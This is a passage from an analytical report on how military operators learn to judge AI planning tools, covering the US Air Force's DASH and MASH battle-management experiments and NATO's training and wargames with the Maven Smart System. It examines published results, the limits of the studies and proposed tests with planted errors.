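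For example, someone who follows this AI at random 74 percent of the time will respond appropriately about 62 percent of the time. Following it at random 84 percent of the time raises that figure to 67 percent. Someone who accepted everything would score 75 percent without catching a single error. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim that a display improved reliance even though it had made operators less careful.

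Feedback looks more promising. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice after a few rounds in which they learned the right answers. According to the paper, people may rarely get such quick and clear feedback in real life. A planner who rejects a crossing site may never find out whether it would have worked.

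An exercise can give operators feedback that they lack in real operations, because the instructors know the right answers. This is a good reason to train operators even if machines become better at assessing themselves. Operators also have to learn how far to trust a machine's confidence score. For this reason, Warmsley and colleagues recommend combining machine self-assessment with training, although they have not tested the combination.

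### Who took part, and what they worked with

These experiments are a long way from a military headquarters:

| Experiment | Participants | The "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 60 people from a university and its surroundings | A person following a script |
| Wu and colleagues | 13 adult volunteers | Software that carried out spoken requests |
| Bowers and colleagues | 60 university students and staff | Software following fixed rules |
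| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Advice labelled as coming from an AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 military cadets | Advice labelled as coming from an AI |
| Warmsley and colleagues | 16 engineers and scientists | Two neural networks |

None of these researchers reported testing serving soldiers. The cadets come closest, but they received no training in the experiment. Soldiers did operate the US Army's robotic vehicles in the 2020 trial that Brewer and colleagues describe, but it assessed what the crews and vehicles could do and did not compare kinds of training.

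Students are reasonable subjects for a first test, and a person following a script can stand in for modern AI better than the software of 2021 would have. But the result could be different with soldiers. They already have drills for passing information, so coordination training might add less. They also have ranks, and a private may be slower than a student to say that the agent is wrong. Johnson and colleagues warn against generalising from one kind of agent and team to others.

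The experiments also provide little evidence about how long skills last after training or whether they carry over to a different agent. Johnson's teams learned the task and flew all five missions within about seven hours. Bowers's participants flew for 16 minutes after their preparation. Neither group of researchers brought people back weeks later or gave them a different agent. An ally that certifies an operator for a year needs to know both, because the operator will forget some of what she learned and the software will change.

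Two allied armies could test whether practice with planted errors helps students catch an AI agent's mistakes, using courses they already run. They could randomly assign half the students in each country to an extra day of this practice with immediate feedback, while the rest spent the day on ordinary planning exercises. Everyone would then take the same test with real planning software, and examiners would count the errors they caught and the good advice they rejected. The armies would repeat the test three months later, and again after a major software update. They would need roughly 100 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of errors caught. Ten students who each saw ten errors would provide that many, but one careless student could miss all ten, so the armies would need well over ten students in each group.

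## The US Air Force's planning experiments with British and Canadian operators

Serving operators have worked with AI planning tools in a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The series began in April 2025, and British and Canadian operators have taken part in some of the experiments. The participants manage air battles as their job, so they are much more like the staff of a real headquarters than students flying a simulated drone are. However, the Air Force designed the experiments to develop software, not to compare kinds of training.

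### How the experiments work

Most of the operators are air battle managers, who follow a battle on radar and other sensors and direct aircraft and weapons. They meet teams of software developers in an unclassified office that the Air Force's 805th Combat Training Squadron has in downtown Las Vegas. Keeping secret data out of the building makes it easier for companies and foreign forces to take part.

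In the wargames described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at home while developers watch, which gives the Air Force a baseline. During the two-week event, the developers write software to help with the same kind of decision, test it in further simulations, and revise it as the battle managers point out problems.

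The Air Force bases the experiments on its Transformational Model, which divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of these belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 experiments covered three of the 13, one at a time:

- **DASH 1** (April) dealt with what action to take towards something on the battlefield, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply.
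- **DASH 2** (July) dealt with which weapon to use against a target.
- **DASH 3** (September) dealt with the whole course of action, including the support that an attack needs, such as refuelling and reconnaissance.

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

American and Canadian operators took part in DASH 1. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, quotes the colonel in charge as saying that the human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. He also said that the machines made about as many errors as people did, but this describes the accuracy of the machines rather than that of the team.

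Some of the extra speed may have come from practice. The crews always worked without the tools first and then with them, in similar scenarios, so by the second attempt they knew what kind of problem to expect. A control group that repeated the exercise without the tools would have shown how much practice helped.

In DASH 2, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The tools were again about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

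Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew would have had roughly 300 options for each problem and about three minutes to consider them. Nobody could have checked them all, although the tools ranked their options, so a crew could start at the top of the list.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the US Space Force on the team that organises DASH, told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the AI took about eight seconds to write ten (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If a planner needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three. Checking only the top three takes six minutes, about ten minutes less than people took,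 but the planner then depends on the software to have ranked a good plan that high.

The Department of War says the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, on speed, quantity and quality. The figures it released describe what the machines produced and do not show how good the crews' final choices were.

### What DASH 3 found

Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for DASH 3, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some problems were standard work for the operators, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a navy ship that had broken down and was drifting.

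Even a simple attack requires many decisions. A bomber may be able to approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks. One route might need a tanker aircraft, and another might need someone to suppress the enemy's air defences first. A course of action has to combine these choices so that the aircraft arrive on time and do not run out of fuel.

The official results come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*:

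| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Courses of action judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Henley does not give scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. She also does not give the number of plans, which affects how reliable the result is. A tool that produced 32 viable plans out of 33 would score 97 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 84 percent. It would also help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from a machine.

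Even so, the gap between 48 and 97 percent is very large, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The best tool produced better plans than the people did on these problems and with this preparation.

### A comparison of machine and human

The 48 percent is for people planning without the tools, and the 97 percent is for plans the software produced, so neither figure is a score for a human-machine team. The Air Force could have produced a third figure for plans that operators chose or corrected with the software's help, but it did not publish one.

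That figure could be higher or lower than 97 percent, depending on what the operators do with plans they reject. Suppose 97 of 100 machine plans are viable, and a crew rejects two of the three unviable plans but also five of the viable ones. It keeps 92 viable plans and one unviable plan, and has seven to replace. If the crew writes the replacements itself and 48 percent of them are viable, it ends up with about 95 viable plans, fewer than if it had accepted everything. If the software produces the replacements and 97 percent of them are viable, the crew ends up with about 99.

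The higher number is optimistic, because software that gets a problem wrong may make the same mistake in its next plan. The lower number may be too pessimistic, because a crew could repair a plan instead of starting again. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than they were, and in DASH 3 the best tool was much stronger than the people.

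People may still be good at judging plans they could not have written in 19 minutes. To find out, the Air Force could save each plan as the software produced it and again after the crew finished with it. Judges could then score both versions without knowing which was which.

### The organisers' own caveats

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the organising team, explained the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew about air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare.

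Operators had noticed the same difficulty in DASH 2. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also valued the tools for suggesting options he would not have considered. The 48 percent is therefore a score for unfamiliar work. The same people would probably have done better at planning an ordinary airstrike, narrowing the software's lead.

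The operators had one hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the weapons data and networks they normally work with. The data were new to the software too, but only the operators had to set aside old habits.

People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included the commander's aims and spreadsheets on the performance of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Part of the machine's advantage may have come from its memory rather than its planning. If so, a good searchable database might have helped the human crews a lot, and at less risk.

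The developers of the winning tool also prepared its briefing by putting the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written instructions into something the software could use. The 97 percent result therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, but the time of under a minute doesn't include the preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever a new weapon arrived or the commander's aims changed, and a mistake could spoil every plan that followed. For a fairer comparison, the Air Force could give some human crews the prepared data without the planning tool.

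Finally, generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management, and Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The result is still useful despite these caveats, because real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, short deadlines and too much to read. But an army should not expect its own planners to score 48 percent, or a newly bought tool to score 97 percent.

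### No hallucinations, but still some errors

Ohlund said that his team had not observed any hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant AI output. By that definition the claim cannot be quite right, because 3 percent of even the best tool's plans were not viable or not tactically valid. The organisers probably meant something narrower, such as software inventing an airfield or missile that does not exist. Giving the tools a fixed set of data makes such inventions less likely, but a plan that uses only real aircraft and weapons can still fail.

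The software made mistakes in DASH 2. Claude gave the example of software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* counts such errors as hallucinations, while the Air Force's account of DASH 3 may not. The kind of mistake matters more than the word, because a planner would notice an imaginary airfield when she looked for it on the map, but to notice the wrong sensor she has to know how the weapon finds its target and remember to check the forecast.

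Claude blamed the short development time, which left too little time for all the necessary checks. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments had produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables, which people consider without being told to. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH 2, reported that the tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise particular messages.

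The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by telling crews that an airfield had closed. This tested whether a crew could change its plan after bad news, but not whether software could read a forecast and avoid an infrared weapon. DASH 3 therefore did not show that developers had solved the weather problem. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, based on interviews with him and Finney, calls it a key one.

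Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for buying the Air Force's command-and-control systems, suggested keeping the uses of AI narrow at first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then check the output because they have a good idea of what it should look like. This is sensible, but the operators in DASH 3 faced problems outside their experience, and the software had its greatest advantage there, where people were least able to catch its mistakes.

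### Rising trust

Many operators were sceptical at the start of DASH 3, but Henley reports that their trust rose steadily as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, said some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions", which were imperfect but a good place to start. This increased her trust in the system.

Her trust may have been reasonable. The developers were improving their software throughout the event, so an operator who never changed her opinion of it would have been ignoring the evidence. But an 80 percent solution could be a plan that needs only a few timings adjusted, or one that leaves the bomber short of fuel because it lacks a tanker.

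Trust that grows with use may still be poorly calibrated. After a week, one operator might trust the tool more in all weather, while another might trust it more only on clear days. Both would tell an interviewer that their trust had grown, but only the second would check the sensor when it was cloudy.

To tell such operators apart, the Air Force would have to record what they did with good and bad plans. Its research laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so it has people who could do this. The Air Force would also need operators with less influence over the software. The participants had spent days advising the developers at the next desk, and people may think well of a tool they helped to improve.

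### Chaining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, or Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and another built the courses of action. Different companies wrote the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the US Space Force worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers.

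In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the tool. The team had a week's practice by then, but the software probably accounts for much of a gain that large. Sochia was talking about speed, however, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the organisers were still analysing the data. Ohlund could offer only initial trends, which also showed faster decisions and more options.

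Accuracy is harder to maintain when each tool builds on the previous one's output. If each of three steps is right 97 percent of the time, all three will be right only about 91 percent of the time. For all 13 steps of battle management, the figure would be about 67 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, that any error ruins the plan and that nobody catches it. Operators could get much better results by checking the work between steps, though they would give up some of the speed.

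The laboratory also gave operators the same screen whichever company's software was running behind it. The Air Force can therefore replace a weak tool with a better one without making operators learn a new layout. But as with a software update, the tool's behavior can change while the screen looks the same, so somebody would have to tell battle managers which tool they were using and how it tends to fail.

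The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, again in an unclassified setting, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The official report came out in September. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory compared baseline runs with runs in which operators had the companies' tools, and showed everyone the measurements as they came in.

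This is the right comparison for judging a team, but the report includes no scores. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, said the event showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's attention. Operators may or may not use that attention to check the machine. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans are viable.

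### What the allies' participation tested

| Experiment | Allied role in the official accounts |
|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Canadian operators took part |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | No allied operators mentioned |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | British and Canadian operators took part |
| MASH, May 2026 | Four allied nations observed |
| DASH, July 2026 | No allied operators mentioned |

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the British and Canadian operators in DASH 3 had the same role as the Americans and that the organisers rotated them through the exercise. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force called the scenario coalition-led. The experiment therefore showed that operators from three countries could work on the same problems with new software, without months of security approvals. The developers also heard from users outside the US Air Force before finishing their designs.

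The published results do not separate the operators by nationality, so the 48 percent could include large differences between countries or none. Even separate scores would be hard to interpret unless each country had sent many people, because one very good or very inexperienced operator could change a small group's average. The organisers also did not compare a mixed crew with a crew from a single country, or test whether a British operator could take over from a Canadian halfway through a task.

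The setting also removed many of the problems that allies face in practice. The organisers supplied the scenario and the data, so nobody had to combine reports from different national AI models or get secret information released to a foreign colleague. Britain and Canada are among America's closest military partners and share its language, so an experiment with them is weak evidence of how well a Turkish or Polish operator would work with the same tools.

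The squadron examined some of these problems in a separate series. In November 2025, participants from all the Five Eyes countries joined Capstone 2025, which tested tools closer to operational use. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) describes efforts to make the American services' systems exchange data in compatible formats. Allied officers took part in the targeting exercises and served as subject experts. The event mainly tested technical and procedural interoperability, and the squadron did not report how well operators from different countries caught the software's mistakes.

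DASH would be a good place to find out. It already has a shared task, a human baseline and unclassified tools, so allies could exchange results more easily than with a secret system. The organisers could plant the same errors, such as an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, in every crew's plans and compare the results by country. They would need more operators from each country than these events usually have, but they could collect results over several events if they kept a fixed version of one tool.

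## NATO's Maven Smart System and the training of its users

Staff in NATO's operational headquarters already share an AI platform, the Maven Smart System. NATO has cleared Maven for real missions, whereas the software that companies brought to the US Air Force's DASH experiments was not ready for operational use. The allies adopted Maven before agreeing on what its users must be able to do, so it is a good case for judging whether common software can substitute for a common standard.

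### What NATO bought

The American company Palantir makes Maven, which grew out of a project the Pentagon set up in 2017. Google was the first contractor but withdrew the next year after its employees protested. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), the US Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million in 2024, and its ceiling has since risen to almost $1.3 billion. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025.

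Maven brings together data that a headquarters would otherwise keep in separate systems. By June 2026, 15 systems were connected, according to Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven. A planner moving a brigade across a river might see her units, the bridges and the latest reports on one map, and ask an AI model about all of them. Users can also build their own applications on the platform. They had built about 50 by that summer, and David expected NATO to have hundreds of builders by the end of the year.

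NATO dates the system's "full technical operational capability" to 22 June 2026. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), Maven then met every requirement of Allied Command Operations, the command that runs NATO's operations. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Some press reports in November still said Maven had only an initial capability, but NATO's announcement is the better evidence. That announcement is about the software and doesn't show how many staff can use it well.

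Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports David's statement that the platform complies with two existing NATO standards, STANAGs 4774 and 4778. Under these agreements, allies mark the classification of their data in a common format and attach the mark to the data. The marks help the software control who may see a report, but they don't help anyone determine whether the person reading it is able to judge it.

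Not every ally is committed to Maven. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes a French alternative and Berthier, the French army's language model for staff officers. The deputy chief of the French army staff asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for something else. Dutch members of parliament have called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years. A French or Dutch officer could therefore use Maven in a NATO headquarters and a different system at home.

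### Connecting the national versions

The US Department of War, Britain, Poland and Sweden have Maven too. In Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*, David says NATO plans to connect its version to theirs, which he calls "peering". He says all the American regional commands and NATO's operational headquarters, SHAPE, already have exactly the same software.

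If the plan works, a Polish brigade could report a damaged bridge in the Polish version, and a planner at a NATO headquarters could see it on her own map soon afterwards. She would not have to phone for the report, and nobody would have to retype it. But she would still not know whether a Polish engineer had inspected the bridge or an AI model had detected the damage in a drone photograph, and the familiar screen might make her less likely to ask.

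Two headquarters that use Maven can also have different tools on it. The platform can run AI models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, and each headquarters can build applications for its own work. An officer who moves from the headquarters in the Netherlands to the one in Naples might therefore find a different tool behind the same menus, as operators could in the US Air Force's experiments.

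### The courses

NATO and the US Army have both published accounts of their Maven training, though the American ones are more detailed.

| Training | Length | Content | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO exercise centre, Norway, August 2025 | Not public | Separate versions for general users and developers | Not public |
| NATO corps, Italy, January 2026 | Not public | Not public in any detail | Not public |
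| US Army, senior leaders | 2 hours | Overview | None mentioned |
| US Army, operators | 6 hours | Maps and layers of data | None mentioned |
| US Army, builders | 40 hours | Turning data into applications | Final project, no published pass mark |

The Norwegian event took place at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, which directs NATO's largest exercises. More than 100 people took part, and Palantir's developers helped staff prepare material for a coming exercise. An officer at the centre called the training "just the beginning" (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). In January 2026 the centre's exercise teams saw a demonstration of new Maven tools.

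The Italian course was for NRDC-ITA, the headquarters that then led the Allied Reaction Force, which NATO keeps ready to deploy quickly. The course ended on 22 January, a week after the force had begun deploying for an exercise with about 10,000 people from 11 countries. NRDC-ITA (2026) wrote that its staff had gained "critical skills and shared understanding", but did not list the skills or explain how the instructors knew that the staff had them.

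The US Army needed to deliver Maven training as quickly as possible because the system was "being fielded so fast," the head of the army's training plan told Stenson (2026) in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. In March the army planned an eight-hour operator course, but by June the course was six hours long, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). Instructors taught it that month to 12 soldiers in Puerto Rico, who also took the builders' course. Operators can use 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot too.

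The builders' course is the most ambitious. In May, instructors from 11 army training centres spent five days on it and brought problems from their own units. One student, a retired logistics officer, leads nine writers who produce operations orders. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) reports that he wanted to automate those orders and have AI reproduce the knowledge of more than 250 experts, but did not yet know how to use the platform to do it.

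A builder who has spent years working with military orders would probably notice if his tool for writing them left out the fuel supply. The captain who operates the tool two years later may never have written an order without it. The army gives the builder 40 hours of training and the operator six, but in this case the operator is the one who needs help spotting a mistake.

Only one document describes a pass mark for ordinary users, and it is a weak source. USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026) outlines a one-day course for everyone in the US Army's command for Europe and Africa. It is a draft labelled unofficial, on a website that does not belong to the army, so instructors may never have taught the course in this form. To pass, students would have to complete five of six tasks without help, such as filtering a table, exporting it and stating its classification. They would spend 45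 minutes on the AI tools, including the limits of the tools' output. But the syllabus says the final exercise "tests interface use, not trusting the AI output", so someone who believed everything the AI wrote could still get full marks.

Six or eight hours may be enough to learn the software, because staff officers already know how to plan, whereas new Patriot operators had to learn a whole job. NATO's courses may also differ from the American ones. But no public account of any of these courses describes students being asked to find an error in the AI's output. If NATO and its members do test for this, publishing the pass mark would help commanders judge their allies' staff without revealing secrets about the software.

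### A warning order in 45 seconds

In November 2026, David brought senior commanders, academics and technology companies to Oxford Brookes University in England for a wargame called Winter Storm 2030, in which Russia threatened NATO in the far north. Companies connected their AI systems to Maven, and AI agents advised the players.

Captain Justin Cobb, a naval officer responsible for maritime aviation, had worked out three military responses with his colleagues. He gave the software a detailed prompt, and 45 seconds later it produced a six-page warning order, which tells units about a coming mission so they can start preparing before the full order arrives. Cobb told Forces News that the software had saved him two days on formatting and language alone.

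The officer would still need time to check the six pages, which might contain 2,400 words and take about ten minutes to read. If they include 40 places, times and unit names that each take a minute to look up, the whole check takes 50 minutes. That is far longer than the software needed, but only about a twentieth of two eight-hour working days. Skipping the check would therefore save him very little time compared with what the software has already saved him.

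Looking up facts in a source other than the draft will catch a wrong port or date, but not a mistake in the officer's own prompt. If he typed the wrong port, the order will match his prompt, so a colleague should compare the order with the commander's original instructions. Before reading the draft, the officer should also spend five minutes listing what the order must cover. Otherwise he may check every sentence and not notice that the order makes no arrangements for fuel.

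Some mistakes are visible only to an expert. During the wargame, an AI agent recommended moving a radar aircraft higher and further from a Russian bomber and destroyer, to where a British air-defence ship could protect it. This may have been sensible, but it could also have shortened the radar's reach towards the Russian forces. An aircraft's radar can detect a ship only as far as the horizon, which is roughly 1.23 nautical miles times the square root of the aircraft's altitude in feet. If the aircraft climbs from 25,000 to 30,000 feet, its range increases from about 194 to 213 nautical miles. If it also moves back 50 miles, the far edge of its coverage moves back about 31 miles. An officer who knows this will ask which ships might be in the strip of sea that the radar no longer covers, while anyone else may notice only that the aircraft is safer.

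Cobb also said that the software would not remove the need to train experts, and that officers should use it as a tool rather than a replacement. But officers become experts partly by writing orders. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that tests of AI models miss the gradual loss of skill among operators and their tendency to rely too much on a machine under stress. Cobb's successors will lose little if the software only formats their orders, but they may never learn what he knows if it also decides what goes into them.

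Errors can also spread between headquarters. Engineers from one company worked overnight to build a process in which AI reads one order and generates further orders from it. If the first order named the wrong port and three lower headquarters used the process to write their own orders, four documents would name the same wrong port, and a busy officer might take their agreement as confirmation. "That didn't exist yesterday," David said of the new process. Building a tool this quickly is an advantage in a wargame, where a failure harms nobody, but in a working headquarters it would mean that the staff had never trained on the tool they were using.

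The wargame's reported results mostly concern time saved. They do not show whether the orders were as good as those officers write without the software.

### Reluctant officers and worried critics

In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, David says that NATO's admirals and generals understand the need for AI. He blames the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather keep using PowerPoint, and calls their thinking dangerous. His concern is reasonable, because an officer who spends two days formatting an order has two fewer days to think about the enemy, and an opponent with faster staff work could act first.

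On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Press coverage of the hearing also mentioned the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that is not evidence that AI chose the target or that a human check failed.

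The war in Iran shows how fast this work has become. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He also said humans would always make the final decision to shoot. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours of work, or 63 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. A large headquarters could find that many analysts, but only if it had planned ahead. Commanders may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the number of strikes alone does not show that anyone rushed the checks.

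The critics want different remedies. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and guarantees are in place, in its paper for talks at the United Nations, *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026). A narrower bill, proposed by three members of Congress from both parties, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). On a platform like Maven, it may be hard to say what counts as such a source. A satellite photograph is not AI, but if AI chose it from 10,000 others, an analyst who looks only at that photograph is not checking the target fully independently.

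David and the critics can both be right, because he is talking about officers who don't use the software and they mean people who approve its output without really examining it. But the same mid-ranking officers would have to do much of the examining. A lieutenant colonel who rejects an AI-written plan may have found a mistake in it, or may just dislike the software. If his superiors assume he belongs to the frozen middle, he will learn to stop objecting.

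NATO could test how well reluctant officers judge plans by giving them and enthusiastic officers the same set of good and bad ones. If the reluctant officers reject everything, David's complaint is fair. If they accept the good plans and catch more of the bad ones than the enthusiastic officers do, he should want them as reviewers. David has an interest in wider use of Maven, just as campaigners against military AI have an interest in its dangers, so test results would be better evidence than either side's impressions.

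### How far common software replaces a common standard

Maven gives the allies common data, a common map and common rules about who can see what, which is an improvement on emailing slides. It does not give them common habits of checking its output, which depend on what each country teaches and how each headquarters works.

Sharing software removes one check that allies have now. Suppose two countries search satellite images with separate AI models, and each model wrongly reports a missile launcher at 5 percent of empty sites. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong at only 1 in 400 empty sites. If both countries run the same model on the same images, both will be wrong at 1 in 20, and a commander who sees two matching reports may feel much surer than she should. NATO can limit this problem because Maven accepts different models, but its users would need to know which model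 produced each report.

On the other hand, a shared platform makes a standard for people much easier to enforce. When NATO issues a STANAG, it relies on each country to report its own progress. With Maven, it could block an AI-drafted order from being sent until the user had entered who checked it and against what source. Some users would fill in the box without checking anything, but a commander could at least ask them about it later. David says the platform already controls access according to each person's identity and permissions. NATO could use the same controls to let only people who had passed a test send orders drafted by Maven, which would put into practice the British suggestion of limiting what each person can do with a machine. If a country skipped the test, its officers could not do part of their job.

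NATO also has a place to develop such a test. In January 2026 it put the Joint Warfare Centre in charge of bringing AI into the alliance's training (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). The centre's staff are using Maven to write the events of an exercise and to suggest how the enemy responds. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a plan to compare this with the old way of working as a baseline. Possible measures include how long it takes to write the events, how many versions the planners can produce, how quickly the enemy responds and how much work the staff save. Experts will also review whether the events are relevant and the enemy's actions credible.

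These measures suit the people who write exercises, but they would not show whether the officers taking part can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The centre could use the same tools to produce, at little cost, the hundreds of plans that allies would need to test that skill with planted errors. It would have to keep the answers away from the AI that advises the players. It would also have to write some of the exercise by hand, or the players might learn only to beat an enemy that behaves like their own software.

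Such a test should not depend on knowing Maven's menus, because the Dutch may replace Palantir's software and the French may prefer their own. Their officers would still need the habit of checking what the software shows about a bridge against an engineer's report.
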